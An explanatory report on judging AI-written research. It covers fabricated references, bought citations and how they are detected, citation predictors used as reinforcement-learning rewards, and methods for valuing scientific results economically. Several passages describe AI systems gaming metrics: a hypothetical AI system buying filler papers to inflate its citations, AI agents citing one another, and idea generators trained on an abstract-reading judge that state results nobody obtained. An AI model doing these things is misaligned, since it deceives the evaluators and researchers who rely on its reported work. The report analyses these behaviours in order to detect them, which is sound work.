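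In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) compared papers from four high-performance computing conferences before and after language models became widely available. They found no references to nonexistent papers in the 2021 proceedings and 38 in the 2025 proceedings, in 13 of 353 papers. The 38 include some references that gave a real paper a rephrased title.

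Fabricated references have little direct effect on citation counts. In the Lancet audit, about one in 24,000 references was fabricated, and a reference to a paper that doesn't exist usually doesn't add to anyone's count. They matter more as evidence that authors didn't look at what they cited. If a model supplied one fake reference that nobody checked, it may also have supplied real references that nobody read, which do raise the cited papers' counts.

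### Telling fraud from error

A fabricated reference does not prove fraud, or even AI use, because the author may have copied it without checking. Xu and colleagues found an untraceable reference in a paper from a 2022 security conference. They also found 16 conference papers that cited a real paper under the same wrong title, and Google Scholar showed 220 citations under that title. Their authors had probably copied it from one another or from a database, and 41.5% of the researchers in the team's survey admitted to pasting in references without checking them. Bienz and colleagues warn that invented references can spread the same way once a database has picked them up.

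A better sign of fraud is that somebody benefits. An invented reference that credits nobody is most likely an accident, but thirty references to one person's papers, in the same order in five unrelated articles, are very unlikely to be accidental. Some cases remain unclear. One of the references that Bienz and colleagues could not find in the cited proceedings matched an unfinished document with empty figures on ResearchGate, a website where researchers share papers. The profile that uploaded it on the day of the conference's submission deadline later added 40 similar papers. The uploads look deliberate, but they don't show who was responsible or what they wanted.

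False publication dates are stronger evidence of intent. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, noticed that language models reuse certain names when they make up experts. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, used the name Elena Vasquez 66% of the time when asked for one fictional expert. They then searched Zenodo, a public repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, for two nonexistent journals that had appeared alongside such names. They found 1,655 records presented as articles in these journals, and Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author.

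The records listed publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but 99% of their identifiers were registered in March or April 2026. An uploader can enter any publication date but cannot change the registration date. The identifiers are genuine, so citation databases can collect these records along with real papers. Nobody has shown that the records have raised anyone's h-index. On ResearchGate, a profile with 35 papers, several with invented coauthors, had no citations in May 2026.

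Other fake papers carry the names of real researchers. In November 2026, Times Higher Education's *‘AI slop’ papers published under prominent academics’ names* (2026) reported that little-known journals were listing high-profile researchers as authors. Alan Said, a computer scientist at the University of Gothenburg, learned from a Google Scholar alert that he had a new paper. According to a Chinese account of the investigation, 机器之心's *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者* (2026), when he complained, the journal's domain registrar told him that the article was gone, but it was still online under another person's name. Two days later it carried a third name. A related journal had published dozens of papers under the names of famous researchers, including Fei-Fei Li and Stuart Russell.

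The journals probably wanted the prestige of these names, but someone could use the same trick to damage a rival. CAP would be especially vulnerable, because it penalises an author for every paper published. An evaluator should therefore ask authors to confirm their list of papers before computing any measure from it.

### Distortion that nobody intends

Language models can also distort citation counts when the references they supply are real. Xu's team asked 13 models, most of them from 2025, for references in 40 areas of computer science. When the team repeated its requests, the papers that recurred most often were famous ones, such as those that introduced NeRF in computer graphics and U-Net in computer vision. References to recent papers were also much less reliable, with 99% of those dated 2025 invalid, compared with 28% of those dated 2000. An author who relies on a model's memory will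 therefore tend to cite papers that were already well known when the model was trained.

People favour famous papers too, and the study did not compare the models' choices with those of human authors on the same topics, so it doesn't show how much the models add to the existing bias. But even a moderate preference could matter if many authors accept the suggestions. Suppose two papers are equally useful and authors who read both are equally likely to cite either, but a model suggests the more famous one 80% of the time. If half of all authors follow the model, the famous paper gets 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 80% = 65% of the new citations. Later models would then be trained on literature in which the gap between the two papers is even larger.

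This makes early citations harder to interpret. A good paper from an unknown AI system may be cited less than it deserves because it is not yet in the models' training data, while a paper that gets early attention, perhaps by luck, may keep gaining citations because it appears in that data. Removing self-citations or bought citations would not correct this, because these authors chose the reference in good faith.

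### Checking where the citations come from

The simplest check is to compute the share of citations that are independent. Alam (2026), in *Where Do Your Citations Come From?*, offers a free tool that does this for individual researchers:

independent share = external citations / citations whose origin is known.

The tool counts a citation as external if it finds no shared papers, coauthors or institutions between the citing and cited authors. Alam's own record has 122 citations, of which 12 are self-citations, 6 come from coauthors, 101 are external and 3 have too little information to classify. Excluding those 3, his external share is 101/119, or 85%. For six other researchers, it ranged from 64% to 86%.

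The fictional author created by Ibrahim's team would have scored 0% before the purchase and 50/430, or 12%, after it. An author who relies on self-citation is therefore easy to detect, but one who bought every citation would score 100%. An honest author can also score low, for instance in a small field where most people have worked together. Alam says the score should not be used in hiring or funding, and he has not yet tested it against independent measures of research quality or integrity. To apply the score to AI systems, an evaluator would also have to know which agents have the same owner or run on the same model, which author databases don't record.

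Bought citations usually arrive in bulk, and Ibrahim and colleagues designed the c²-index to detect this. An author's c²-index is the largest number n such that n papers each cite the author at least n times. One suspicious author had exactly 45 citations from each of 45 papers, and so a c²-index of 45, while the 99th percentile among scientists with at least 100 citations is 12. Some Nobel laureates also have a c²-index above 40, because later papers often cite many of their papers together, but these bulk citations are only a small part of their total. The team therefore multiplies the c²-index by the share of the author's citations that come from these n papers. No Nobel laureate scores above 2 on this adjusted index, while four scientists involved in public scandals all score above 5.

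The 40-paper attack would stand out immediately. All the system's citations come from 20 papers that each cite it 20 times, so its adjusted index is 20. To avoid detection, the system could cite itself only once per paper, but it would then need 400 citing papers instead of 20. That raises the total to 420 papers, nearly twice as many as the 0.1 discount requires. At 35 cents per filler paper, the attack would still cost only $147.

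An evaluator can also look for groups of papers with unusually similar reference lists. Ibrahim's team did this for the journal that supplied most of the citations the team had bought, linking any two papers that shared a reference. In five clusters, they found 11 authors who had each received at least 10 citations from each of several papers. The same method can reveal AI agents that repeatedly cite one another. However, papers on the same topic also share references, and papers written with the same language model may share even more, because the model tends to cite the same famous works. A cluster is therefore a reason to read the papers in it, but not proof of collusion.

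### Checking whether anyone used the work

If a paper has many citations but hardly any downloads, its citing authors may not have read it. This is a weak test for inflated citations, because honest authors also cite papers they haven't opened. Xu and colleagues mention an earlier estimate that people copy a substantial fraction of their citations from other papers without consulting the original. Download counts are also easy to fake with a script, and they may greatly undercount AI readers, since a thousand agents could work from one stored copy.

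A more informative check is whether the citing paper's main text mentions the cited work. Ibrahim's team examined 50 papers that heavily cited one of five suspicious authors. In 18 of them, the main text mentioned none of the references to that author. Software can run this check on thousands of papers, but a language model can easily write a sentence around each planted reference, so the check will mostly catch careless citation sellers. A person, or a carefully tested model, still has to judge whether anything in the citing paper depends on the cited work.

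If a paper cites several nonexistent papers, an evaluator can reasonably ignore its other citations as well. But people need to check the references that the software flags. Of the 2,530 that Xu's software flagged, 1,301 turned out to be valid and another 490 were websites and other non-academic sources. The team could not have relied on a language model for this check. When the 13 models classified 100 references as valid or invalid, they were right only 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing, though newer models may do better.

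Checking for fabricated references may become less useful. Bienz and colleagues could not get GPT-5 to invent a reference outright, although its references still had extra words and wrong authors. Xu's team found that 51% of GPT-5's references were invalid, but they compared titles, so a real paper with a garbled title could count as invalid. Either way, a system that looks up every reference before citing it won't cite fabricated ones, but it may not have read the papers.

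The invented authors' names are another temporary clue. The name Elena Vasquez appeared in 66% of Claude Sonnet 4's answers but only 10% of Claude Opus 4.7's. Brzozowski adds in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) that names may not identify a particular model for long, because all models now train on web pages full of these names.

### Looking for sudden bursts

Manufactured citations often arrive all at once. Ibrahim's team searched about 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles for authors whose citations had increased tenfold in one year, where that increase made up at least a quarter of their total. Only 1,016 authors with at least 10 publications and 200 citations met this condition. Among the authors the team then examined, the five most suspicious had 96% fewer peak-year citations in Scopus, which is more selective, than in Google Scholar. The drop was 43%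 for similar authors without suspicious patterns.

The Zenodo records show a burst in publications, from one or two a month through 2025 to 991 in March 2026. Evaluators looking for such bursts should use the date the database registered each paper, because the uploaders invented publication dates spread over several years.

AI research makes bursts of citations harder to interpret, because honest work now arrives in bursts too. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once in October, and a proof of a famous conjecture can attract hundreds of citations within months. A seller can also avoid creating a burst by delivering a few citations a month. Timing can help an evaluator decide which citing papers to read first, but it may not distinguish a real discovery from a bulk purchase.

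## Predicting citations before they arrive, and training on the prediction

Even if nobody manipulates citation counts, they arrive too late to train an AI system, which needs a score for every attempt. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) scored about 32,000 research ideas in a single run of reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

When a paper is too new to have a citation count, developers can use a citation prediction, a model's estimate at or before publication of how much later papers will cite it. They train the model on old papers with known citation counts and then apply it to new text, which takes seconds. Buying citations doesn't raise the prediction because the model's only input is the text, though an author could still raise it by rewriting the paper.

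### How predictable citations are

Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, compared predictions of citations with predictions of review scores. They collected submissions from OpenReview, the website where ICLR and many other conferences review papers, and turned each title and abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then trained a small neural network to pick which of two papers had more citations per month, or which had the higher review score, where guessing would be right half the time.

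| Papers compared | Picked the more cited paper | Picked the better reviewed paper |
|---|---|---|
| All of OpenReview | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| NeurIPS only | 60.3% | 58.4% |
| ICLR only | 64.8% | 59.4% |

Review scores were harder to predict than citations each time, and across all conferences the network did no better than guessing. Hoepner and colleagues point out that conferences have different standards, so the same paper could get 0.6 at one and 0.8 at another. Noise probably matters too, because a review score averages a few opinions that barely agree, while a citation count adds up many authors' decisions.

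Most of the useful information was in the title and abstract. In a separate collection of computational linguistics papers, the network picked the more cited paper 66.5% of the time from the title and abstract and 61.5% of the time from the research hypothesis alone. Adding the rest of the paper or its references helped only marginally. Abstracts probably do better than hypotheses because they report results. Phrases such as "a speedup compared to state-of-the-art systems" consistently raised the prediction.

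A citation prediction can't replace a review, because citations and review scores measure different things. Among 15,002 accepted papers, the correlation between the two was only 0.193. It would probably be higher if rejected papers were included, but some phrases, such as "efficient exploration", raised the prediction for one and lowered it for the other.

### Learning to pick the more cited paper

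Tong and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback. From 2.1 million papers on the preprint server arXiv, they paired papers from the same subject category and a similar date, so that one would not have more citations just because it was older or in a busier field. They kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. For example, they would exclude a pair with 40 and 30 citations, because the difference is only 25% of 40. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

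They then trained a language model, the judge, on these pairs. The judge gets both papers' titles, abstracts and publication dates, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations. It answers eight times for each pair and earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely, without giving the judge any criteria for what makes a paper good.

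In the tests, the judge saw each pair of papers in both orders and had to pick the right paper both times, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best trained judge was right on 82.7% of 1,000 pairs, up from 69.7% before training. The best model without this training, GPT-5.4, was right on 81.6%. The difference of 11 pairs could easily be chance, and GPT-5.4 did better in computer science. But the trained judge is a fairly small open model, so it is cheap to run many thousands of times.

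This test was easier than an evaluator's real task. The citation counts in each pair differed by at least 32, and by at least half of the higher count, so no pair was close. The judge could also recall some answers instead of predicting them. When it compared two papers from 2018, one of them about the software library Open3D, its reasoning included Open3D's count of over 10,000 citations by 2025.

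A second test used 904 pairs of papers from 2025, and the judge was right on 83.1%, up from 71.7%. For the 194 pairs from September to December, after the release of the underlying model, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 81.4%. The model can't have seen those papers, so memory doesn't explain the gain. The citation counts date from July 2026, when the oldest papers were less than 19 months old, so the judge was predicting early attention, which may not last.

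Tong and colleagues also checked whether the judge had merely learned to recognise well-known authors or popular topics. They built 541 pairs in which the same computer science professor was linked to both papers, and 245 pairs with very similar titles and abstracts. Training still improved accuracy on these pairs by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points. Training a judge only on computer science also raised its accuracy in physics from 64.4% to 70.9%. On 160 pairs of biology preprints, the main judge's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 70.6%, which is only nine more pairs judged correctly.

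The judge also identified the ICLR submission with the higher review score in 88.5% of pairs. Tong and colleagues used only the best-rated and worst-rated tenth of each year's submissions, and the typical pair differed by 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. Telling those apart is much easier than ranking two ordinary submissions, so the result doesn't contradict the 59.4% that Hoepner and colleagues' network achieved.

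### Rewarding an idea generator

Tong and colleagues then used a judge to train a second model, the generator. The generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes the title and abstract of a possible follow-up. It writes G ideas for the same paper, and the judge compares every idea with every other. The reward for idea i is its win rate within the group:

r_i = (1 / (G − 1)) × Σ_{j ≠ i} s(i, j),

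where s(i, j) is 1 if idea i beats idea j and 0 if it loses. In the actual runs G was 8, which meant 28 comparisons for each paper.

Suppose there are four ideas. A beats B, C and D, B beats C and D, and C beats D. The rewards are:

| Idea | Wins | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 2/3 |
| C | 1 of 3 | 1/3 |
| D | 0 of 3 | 0 |

Training makes ideas like A and B more likely and ideas like C and D less likely. The judge doesn't have to be consistent. If it preferred D to A, A's reward would drop to 2/3 and D's would rise to 1/3.

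The average reward in a group is always 1/2, because every comparison has one winner and one loser. If all four ideas are bad, training still reinforces the two least bad ones. The win rate is therefore useful for improving a generator, but not for deciding whether any of the ideas is worth a year of work.

To test the generator, Tong and colleagues asked three other language models which of two ideas would get more citations, and took a majority vote. The larger generator beat its untrained version on 81.5% of 200 papers from the training period and on 83.0% of 200 later ones. Its average win rate against ideas from the three voting models rose from 30.3% to 54.2% with training.

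Much of this improvement did not depend on citation data. When Tong and colleagues trained the same generator using a judge not trained on the citation pairs, the generator still beat its untrained version 73.0% of the time on papers from the training period and 70.5% on later ones. The first figure is 23 points above an even match, compared with 31.5 points for the citation-trained judge, so most of the gain apparently came from training against a language model judge of any kind.

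Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the ideas. The win rates therefore show that the generator writes abstracts that language models predict will be cited. They don't measure whether the ideas work, and Chenglei Si's studies found that AI ideas lost their lead over human ones once people had carried them out.

### What a generator learns from a judge of abstracts

The generator writes its proposals as abstracts, so it reports results that don't exist. In one, it proposed MarketFlow, a financial reasoning system that would adapt to live market data, and wrote that MarketFlow "reduces reasoning errors compared to static models", although nobody had built it. The untrained version also invented results, so training did not cause this. But a judge that reads only abstracts can't penalise invented results and may well reward them, because real papers that claim strong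 results tend to be cited more.

A generator can also learn to make an idea more appealing without improving it. One of the models that voted in the tests chose a proposal partly because it was "better-branded". That is a reasonable way to predict citations, since a good name does help a paper get cited.

*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) tried to remove some of these cues. Kale and colleagues object that Tong and colleagues compare papers with different aims, which lets a judge rely on a topic's popularity or on the wording of the results in the abstract. They had a language model extract the research goal and main idea from each computer science paper, leaving out the results. They then trained a scoring model to place each goal and idea in one of five citation levels, from almost none to at least 40 a year. It picked the right level 48.0%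 of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.

They used this score to train a generator that receives a research goal and proposes an idea for it. Three language models voted on whether each idea was impactful compared with the idea in the original paper. The share that passed rose from 30.66% to 51.66%. The pass rate depends heavily on the evaluator. GPT-4.1 alone passed 81.8% of the trained generator's ideas, while GPT-5.1 passed only 19.9%, but all three evaluators rated the trained generator highest.

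Fixing the goal is an improvement because a generator can't raise its score by switching to a more fashionable problem. But each paper supplies only one idea for its goal, so the scoring model's training data never included two ideas for the same goal with different outcomes. Much of the model's accuracy may therefore come from differences in how popular the goals are. Leaving out results didn't fully work either. In one published example, about detecting faked faces, the trained generator wrote that its idea "achieves state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets" in tests that never took place. The untrained version's output included no such claim.

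### Other signals and other tests

*MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026) predicts how many citations a paper will have after one to five years, using its title, abstract and date. For papers from early 2021, the five-year predictions had a rank correlation of 0.62 with actual citations. The model ranks all fields together, so some of this correlation may only reflect that computer scientists and mathematicians cite at different rates. The correlation was lower, at 0.47, for PageRank, which gives more weight to citations from highly cited papers.

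Rasool, Huang and colleagues (*ReviewGuard*, 2026) built a score to help editors notice good papers that reviewers reject. They first trained a language model on human reviews, then rewarded it for ratings close to a target based on later citations. The target was one rating point for every five citations, up to 10. They tested the model on 2,365 papers that a conference had rejected and another venue later published.

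Their main result is a rank correlation of 0.776 with later citations, compared with 0.492 for the human reviewers, but it covers only the 1,000 most cited of the 2,365 papers, which an editor can't identify in advance. On all 2,365 papers, the correlation was 0.612. A score of 7 or more flagged only 9.5%, or about 20, of the 211 papers that went on to get at least 29 citations. The human reviewers rated about three of them that highly.

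Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) reject citations as the training signal in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*. They argue that citations take years, depend on author networks and journal prestige, and aren't available to the people who decide whether an idea is worth pursuing. They instead trained models to predict which of four journal tiers published a study, given a short description of its research question and theory. In management research, their best model was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 41.6% for a majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members.

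| Source | What the model predicts | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Which of two papers has more citations | 904 pairs from 2025 | 83.1% (guessing: 25%) |
| Kale and colleagues | One of five levels of citations per year | 7,496 papers | 48.0% (guessing: about 20%) |
| Li and Jacobson | Citations after five years | Papers from early 2021 | Rank correlation 0.62 |
| Rasool and colleagues | A rating that follows later citations | 2,365 rejected papers | Rank correlation 0.61 |
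| Gong and colleagues | One of four journal tiers | 120 or 200 studies in each of eight fields | 55.0% to 85.5% (guessing: 25%) |

Journal tiers are available as soon as a paper appears, so they are a faster signal than citations. They are still a proxy, and every article in a journal gets the same label whatever its quality. If a field's lower-tier journals cover different subjects from its top journals, a model can also score well by recognising the subject. That might partly explain the high accuracy in psychology, 85.5%.

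### Worth or popularity

A good citation predictor has learned what researchers cite. It recognises worth only as far as researchers cite papers for their worth.

Some reasons to expect citations are also signs that a paper added to knowledge. Tong and colleagues' judge preferred the Open3D library to a paper about a single algorithm on the grounds that many researchers would use the library, and a tool that thousands of people use has probably added something to knowledge. The judge's results on pairs of papers with the same professor or a similar topic also suggest that it learned more than which authors are famous and which topics are in fashion.

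In other cases, the prediction has little to do with the quality of the work. One of the 2025 pairs consisted of a report on Kimi k1.5, a commercial language model, and a paper with computer-checked proofs about a way of making neural networks follow logical rules. Both were computer science papers and appeared a day apart, but matching them by field and date did not make them equally popular. The judge called the second paper "rigorous and valuable" and still correctly predicted that the first would get more citations. It also picked the paper with the higher Altmetric score 86.3% of the time. Altmetric scores measure online attention, such as news stories and social media posts.

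In the ReviewGuard experiments, Rasool and colleagues checked this more directly by removing the body of each paper, leaving the model with little more than the title and abstract. The score's correlation with later citations changed by less than 0.04. The score therefore barely depends on the methods, experiments and proofs, which a reviewer would need to see to judge whether a paper is correct. Simple statistical models without a language model, using features such as topic, year, venue and author information, reached 0.53 on the 1,000 most cited papers, compared with 0.492 for human reviewers.

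Li and Jacobson found something similar when they used MIRAI to choose among new ideas. In each of 300 trials, Claude Haiku 4.5 combined an influential older paper with a recent one and wrote 32 proposals, and MIRAI picked the one with the highest predicted impact. GPT-5.4 then compared that pick with a single proposal based on a randomly chosen recent paper. MIRAI's picks scored 0.82 points higher on significance, on a ten-point scale, and 0.24 higher on clarity. Scores for novelty and technical soundness were nearly the same. MIRAI had also chosen which recent papers to build on, so some of the gain in significance may come from starting with a popular paper.

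When Claude Haiku made the picks instead, GPT-5.4 rated them higher than MIRAI's in 62% of pairs and lower in 22%. MIRAI rated its own picks higher in 96.3% of the same pairs. Neither result settles which ideas are better, because language models may favor the same kinds of ideas, and MIRAI's picks were by definition the ones it scored highest. Li and Jacobson stopped at 32 proposals because they worried that with more, the winning proposal would be one that exploited quirks of the embedding.

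It is tempting to assume that a predictor that correlates well with citations must also correlate with worth, but this doesn't follow. If predictions correlate with citations at a, and citations correlate with worth at b, then the correlation between predictions and worth can be anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If a = 0.62, as for MIRAI, and we assume b = 0.5, the correlation between predictions and worth could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.99. It is ab = 0.31 if predictions are related to worth only through citations, higher if the model picks up signs of quality that citations reflect poorly, and lower if it mainly picks up fashion.

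An evaluator therefore has to test predictions against something other than citations. One way to test for correctness is to collect pairs of studies, one that independent laboratories replicated and one that they tried and failed to replicate, and check which the predictor scores higher. To test for importance, experts could rate older papers without seeing their citation counts.

### Checking ideas against later papers

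Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, replaces prediction with a look back. An AI system proposes ideas using only papers from before June 2023, and software compares the ideas with 27,589 AI papers from the following 30 months. If nothing is similar enough, the idea scores zero. Otherwise it gets the score of its best match:

score = 0.6 × (citations, scaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 × (1 if a top conference published the paper, otherwise 0).

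Jiang compared two ways of using the same language model to propose 100 ideas each. One looked up earlier papers first, and the other received only the name of a topic. The first system's ideas scored 0.297 on average and the second's scored 0.119. A language model judge rated the two sets about the same, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the first system's ideas, those the judge rated as more novel tended to score lower (correlation −0.29). The correlation for the second system was −0.14, which could be chance.

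Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that sound novel. His example is a game-theoretic framework for aligning systems of several AI agents, which the judge rated 8 out of 10 but which matched no later paper. He considers it too vague to publish. His conclusion seems plausible, but the method would produce a negative correlation with novelty even if the judge were right. An idea that nobody else had in those 30 months scores zero, whether it was empty or ahead of its time. Jiang calls this conformity bias and accepts it as a reasonable tradeoff for measuring whether an idea anticipates real research.

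The score also reflects impact less than the formula suggests. Citations are scaled by the most cited paper in the pool, so nearly every other paper gets a value close to zero. The first system's median score was 0.403, probably 0.4 for matching a top-conference paper plus 0.003 for that paper's citations. The typical idea was therefore scored mostly on whether it resembled a paper that a top conference later accepted. An idea in a crowded area has more chances to match one.

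The language model may also have read some of the papers it was supposed to anticipate, because its training data ran until December 2023. Jiang describes the six months from June to December as a safety margin, but the data would have to end before June 2023 to provide one. Both systems used the same model, so this probably affects their absolute scores more than the difference between them.

HindSight is a useful check on a judge that favors grand, vague proposals. It can't show whether training on citations improves research, because it rewards proposals for being close to popular work, and a citation-trained generator learns to produce such proposals.

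### How training on predictions could narrow research

A small preference for fashionable topics can have a large effect once a generator trains on it. Suppose a fashionable idea beats an unfashionable one 70% of the time, and two ideas of the same kind are evenly matched. If 30% of the generator's ideas are fashionable, their average win rate in a large group is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 70% = 64%. For unfashionable ideas it is 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 50% = 44%. Training therefore raises the share of fashionable ideas. When that share reaches 90%, the win rates are 52% and 32%. The gap is still 20 points, so training keeps favoring fashionable ideas until there are almost no unfashionable ones left.

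Developers can limit this by penalising a generator for moving too far from its original behaviour. Tong and colleagues apply only a weak penalty, with a weight of 0.001 for the generator compared with 0.03 for the judge. They report win rates but don't report how varied the ideas are. A generator that proposed variations on one theme for all 200 test papers could still have a high win rate. Developers could check for this by measuring how similar the ideas are to one another before and after training.

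The effect could grow if people act on the predictions. Rasool and colleagues warn that papers with low predicted impact may become less visible and so get fewer citations. The prediction would then look accurate, and the next predictor would train on citation counts that the first had influenced. Language models already tend to suggest famous papers when authors ask them for references, which would add to the effect.

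An evaluator can guard against this by ignoring the predictions for a random share of papers and ideas. If some of the work predicted to get few citations receives the same attention as the rest, the evaluator can learn from its later citations how often the predictor was wrong. Publishing predictions before the outcome is known also helps. Li and Jacobson have listed the twenty papers from April 2025 to April 2026 that they expect to have the most citations after five years, and anyone can check the list in 2031.

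## Estimating the economic value of a scientific result

Every estimate of a result's economic value compares the world with the result to a world without it. Nobody can observe the second world, which economists call the counterfactual, so the estimator has to assume what would have happened. An economist who links a paper to a patent and the patent to a share price has to assume far more than a company that measures its own savings.

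### Savings and revenue

The most direct method is to find an organisation that uses the result and measure what changed:

annual value = share of a resource saved × annual cost of that resource − annual cost of using the result.

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, has produced some of the best-documented savings from AI research. It repeatedly changes a program, tests each version and builds on the ones that do best. According to Google DeepMind (2025), AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres that had been in use for over a year and recovers, on average, 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. If Google would otherwise have bought that capacity, the rule saves $70 million for every $10 billion the company spends on computing. The saving is smaller if the recovered machines run jobs that weren't worth buying machines for.

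Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports newer results but gives no dollar figures. AlphaEvolve cut write amplification, the ratio of data written to data that users asked to store, by 20% in Google's Spanner database. It also contributed to a compiling method that reduces the storage software takes up by nearly 9%. With AlphaEvolve, the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and FM Logistic improved its delivery routing by 10.4%, which saves over 15,000 kilometres of driving a year.

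FM Logistic's 10.4% and Google's 0.7% can't be compared without knowing what each is a percentage of. FM Logistic's saving is about 15,000 km of driving a year, worth about €22,500 if a kilometre costs €1.50. This is a tiny fraction of what 0.7% of Google's computing is worth.

The main error in this method is to assume that nobody else would have found the improvement. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast store of recently used data), a job that had previously taken people months of concentrated effort. If engineers would have found the same rules six months later, AlphaEvolve deserves credit for the labour it saved them and for six months of savings from the rules, but not for the savings after that. The developer also chose which cases to publish, as with AI-written papers.

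Revenue is easier to observe than savings, but it leaves out whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay. Any Google Cloud customer has been able to use AlphaEvolve since July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). Suppose a customer spends $1 million a year training a model, halves that cost with AlphaEvolve and pays Google $100,000. Google's revenue is then only a fifth of the $500,000 saved.

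### The cost of the labour replaced

When nobody has measured savings, an evaluator can ask how long people would have taken to do the same work:

labour equivalent = hours people would have needed × cost per hour.

Scripps AI Enablement reports that collaborators of the team behind Kosmos, an AI research system, judged a 20-cycle run to be worth about six months of their own research time. If a researcher costs $120,000 a year including overheads, six months of their time would cost about $60,000.

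This figure is a cost, and it may be far from what the result is worth. A scientist can spend six months on a question whose answer nobody needs, and a machine that answers it in a day has produced something equally useless. The benefit of using the machine is at most the smaller of two amounts, what the answer is worth and what the human work would have cost:

benefit = min(worth of the answer, cost of human work) − cost of the run.

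Kosmos cost $200 a run when it launched in late 2025. If a run produces an answer worth $5,000 to a laboratory, the laboratory gains $4,800. The gain is the same even if hiring a researcher to find that answer would have cost $60,000, because the laboratory would never have paid that much for it.

The number of months is also uncertain. People who already know an answer may misjudge how long they would have taken to find it, and the estimate leaves out the time needed to check the AI's work. If a report contains 100 statements and each takes two hours to check, checking takes 200 of the roughly 1,000 hours saved.

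The labour equivalent will also become less informative as AI gets cheaper. Once several systems can do the same analysis for $200, a laboratory that lost access to one would use another, so having the first would save it far less than $60,000.

### Prizes, bounties and other willingness to pay

A prize shows what somebody was willing to pay for a result, but the amount doesn't measure the result's value. An example is the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations that describe the motion of fluids can break down. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) presents an internal system's proof that the equations can break down. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about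 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million for computing and electricity, and that OpenAI would not seek the prize.

The prize is $1 million and OpenAI spent at least $10 million, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) describes the problem as having no clear practical value. None of these measures the worth of the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute set the same prize for all seven problems, and its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) explains that the money was meant to show the public that mathematics still had important open problems, to encourage work on the hardest ones, and to recognise historic achievements. Paul Erdős offered $500 for settling his unit-distance conjecture, which reflects his budget more than the importance of the question. OpenAI's spending is evidence that it expected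 to gain something, but the gain could have come from publicity or from learning how to coordinate 10,000 agents.

A bounty is a better guide to value when the payment depends on use. In 2009, for example, several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to subsidise pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers received the money only for supplying doses that countries had asked for.

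Patent renewals show how much owners are willing to pay, on a smaller scale. In the United States, a patent owner must pay fees after 3.5, 7.5 and 11.5 years to keep the patent in force. An owner who pays $4,000 presumably expects the remaining years of protection to be worth at least that much. This method can separate worthless patents from the rest, but it can't distinguish a patent worth $10,000 from one worth $10 million.

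### How share prices react to patents

Investors put their own money behind their opinions of a company's inventions. In *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017) used this to estimate the private value of patents granted to American companies from 1926 to 2010. They looked at how a company's share price moved, relative to the market, over three days starting with the day of the grant. Their formula is

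patent value = E[v | R] × M / ((1 − p) × N).

R is the share's return relative to the market, and v is the part of that return due to the patent. E[v | R] is the best guess of the patent's contribution, given the return. M is the company's total market value, and N is the number of patents it received that day. The formula includes p, the probability of a grant, because investors partly expect the grant. If they already think a grant is 56% likely, the figure Kogan and colleagues used, the price moves by only the remaining 44% of the patent's value.

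The difficult part is v, because share prices also move for hundreds of other reasons. Kogan and colleagues estimated that patents account for only about 1.45% of the variation in returns around a grant. They also assumed that a patent can't be worth less than nothing. With random price movements of standard deviation σ, and d = 0.0145, the best guess is

E[v | R] = dR + s × φ(dR/s) / Φ(dR/s), where s = σ√d,

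and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve.

Consider a company worth $10 billion that receives one patent, with σ at 4%:

| Share price relative to the market | Estimated value of the patent |
|---|---|
| Falls 5% | $82 million |
| Unchanged | $87 million |
| Rises 5% | $94 million |

The estimate barely depends on how investors reacted. It depends much more on the company's size: the same patent would get a value a hundred times higher at a company a hundred times larger. The method is therefore unsuitable for valuing a single result. It works better for averages over many patents, where much of the noise cancels out. Kogan and colleagues found that patents with higher estimated values also tended to receive more citations from later patents.

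The method also works only for results patented by listed companies. This excludes most university research, all pure mathematics and the work of unlisted companies. A patent also does not show how much AI contributed, because American law requires a human inventor.

### Patents that cite papers

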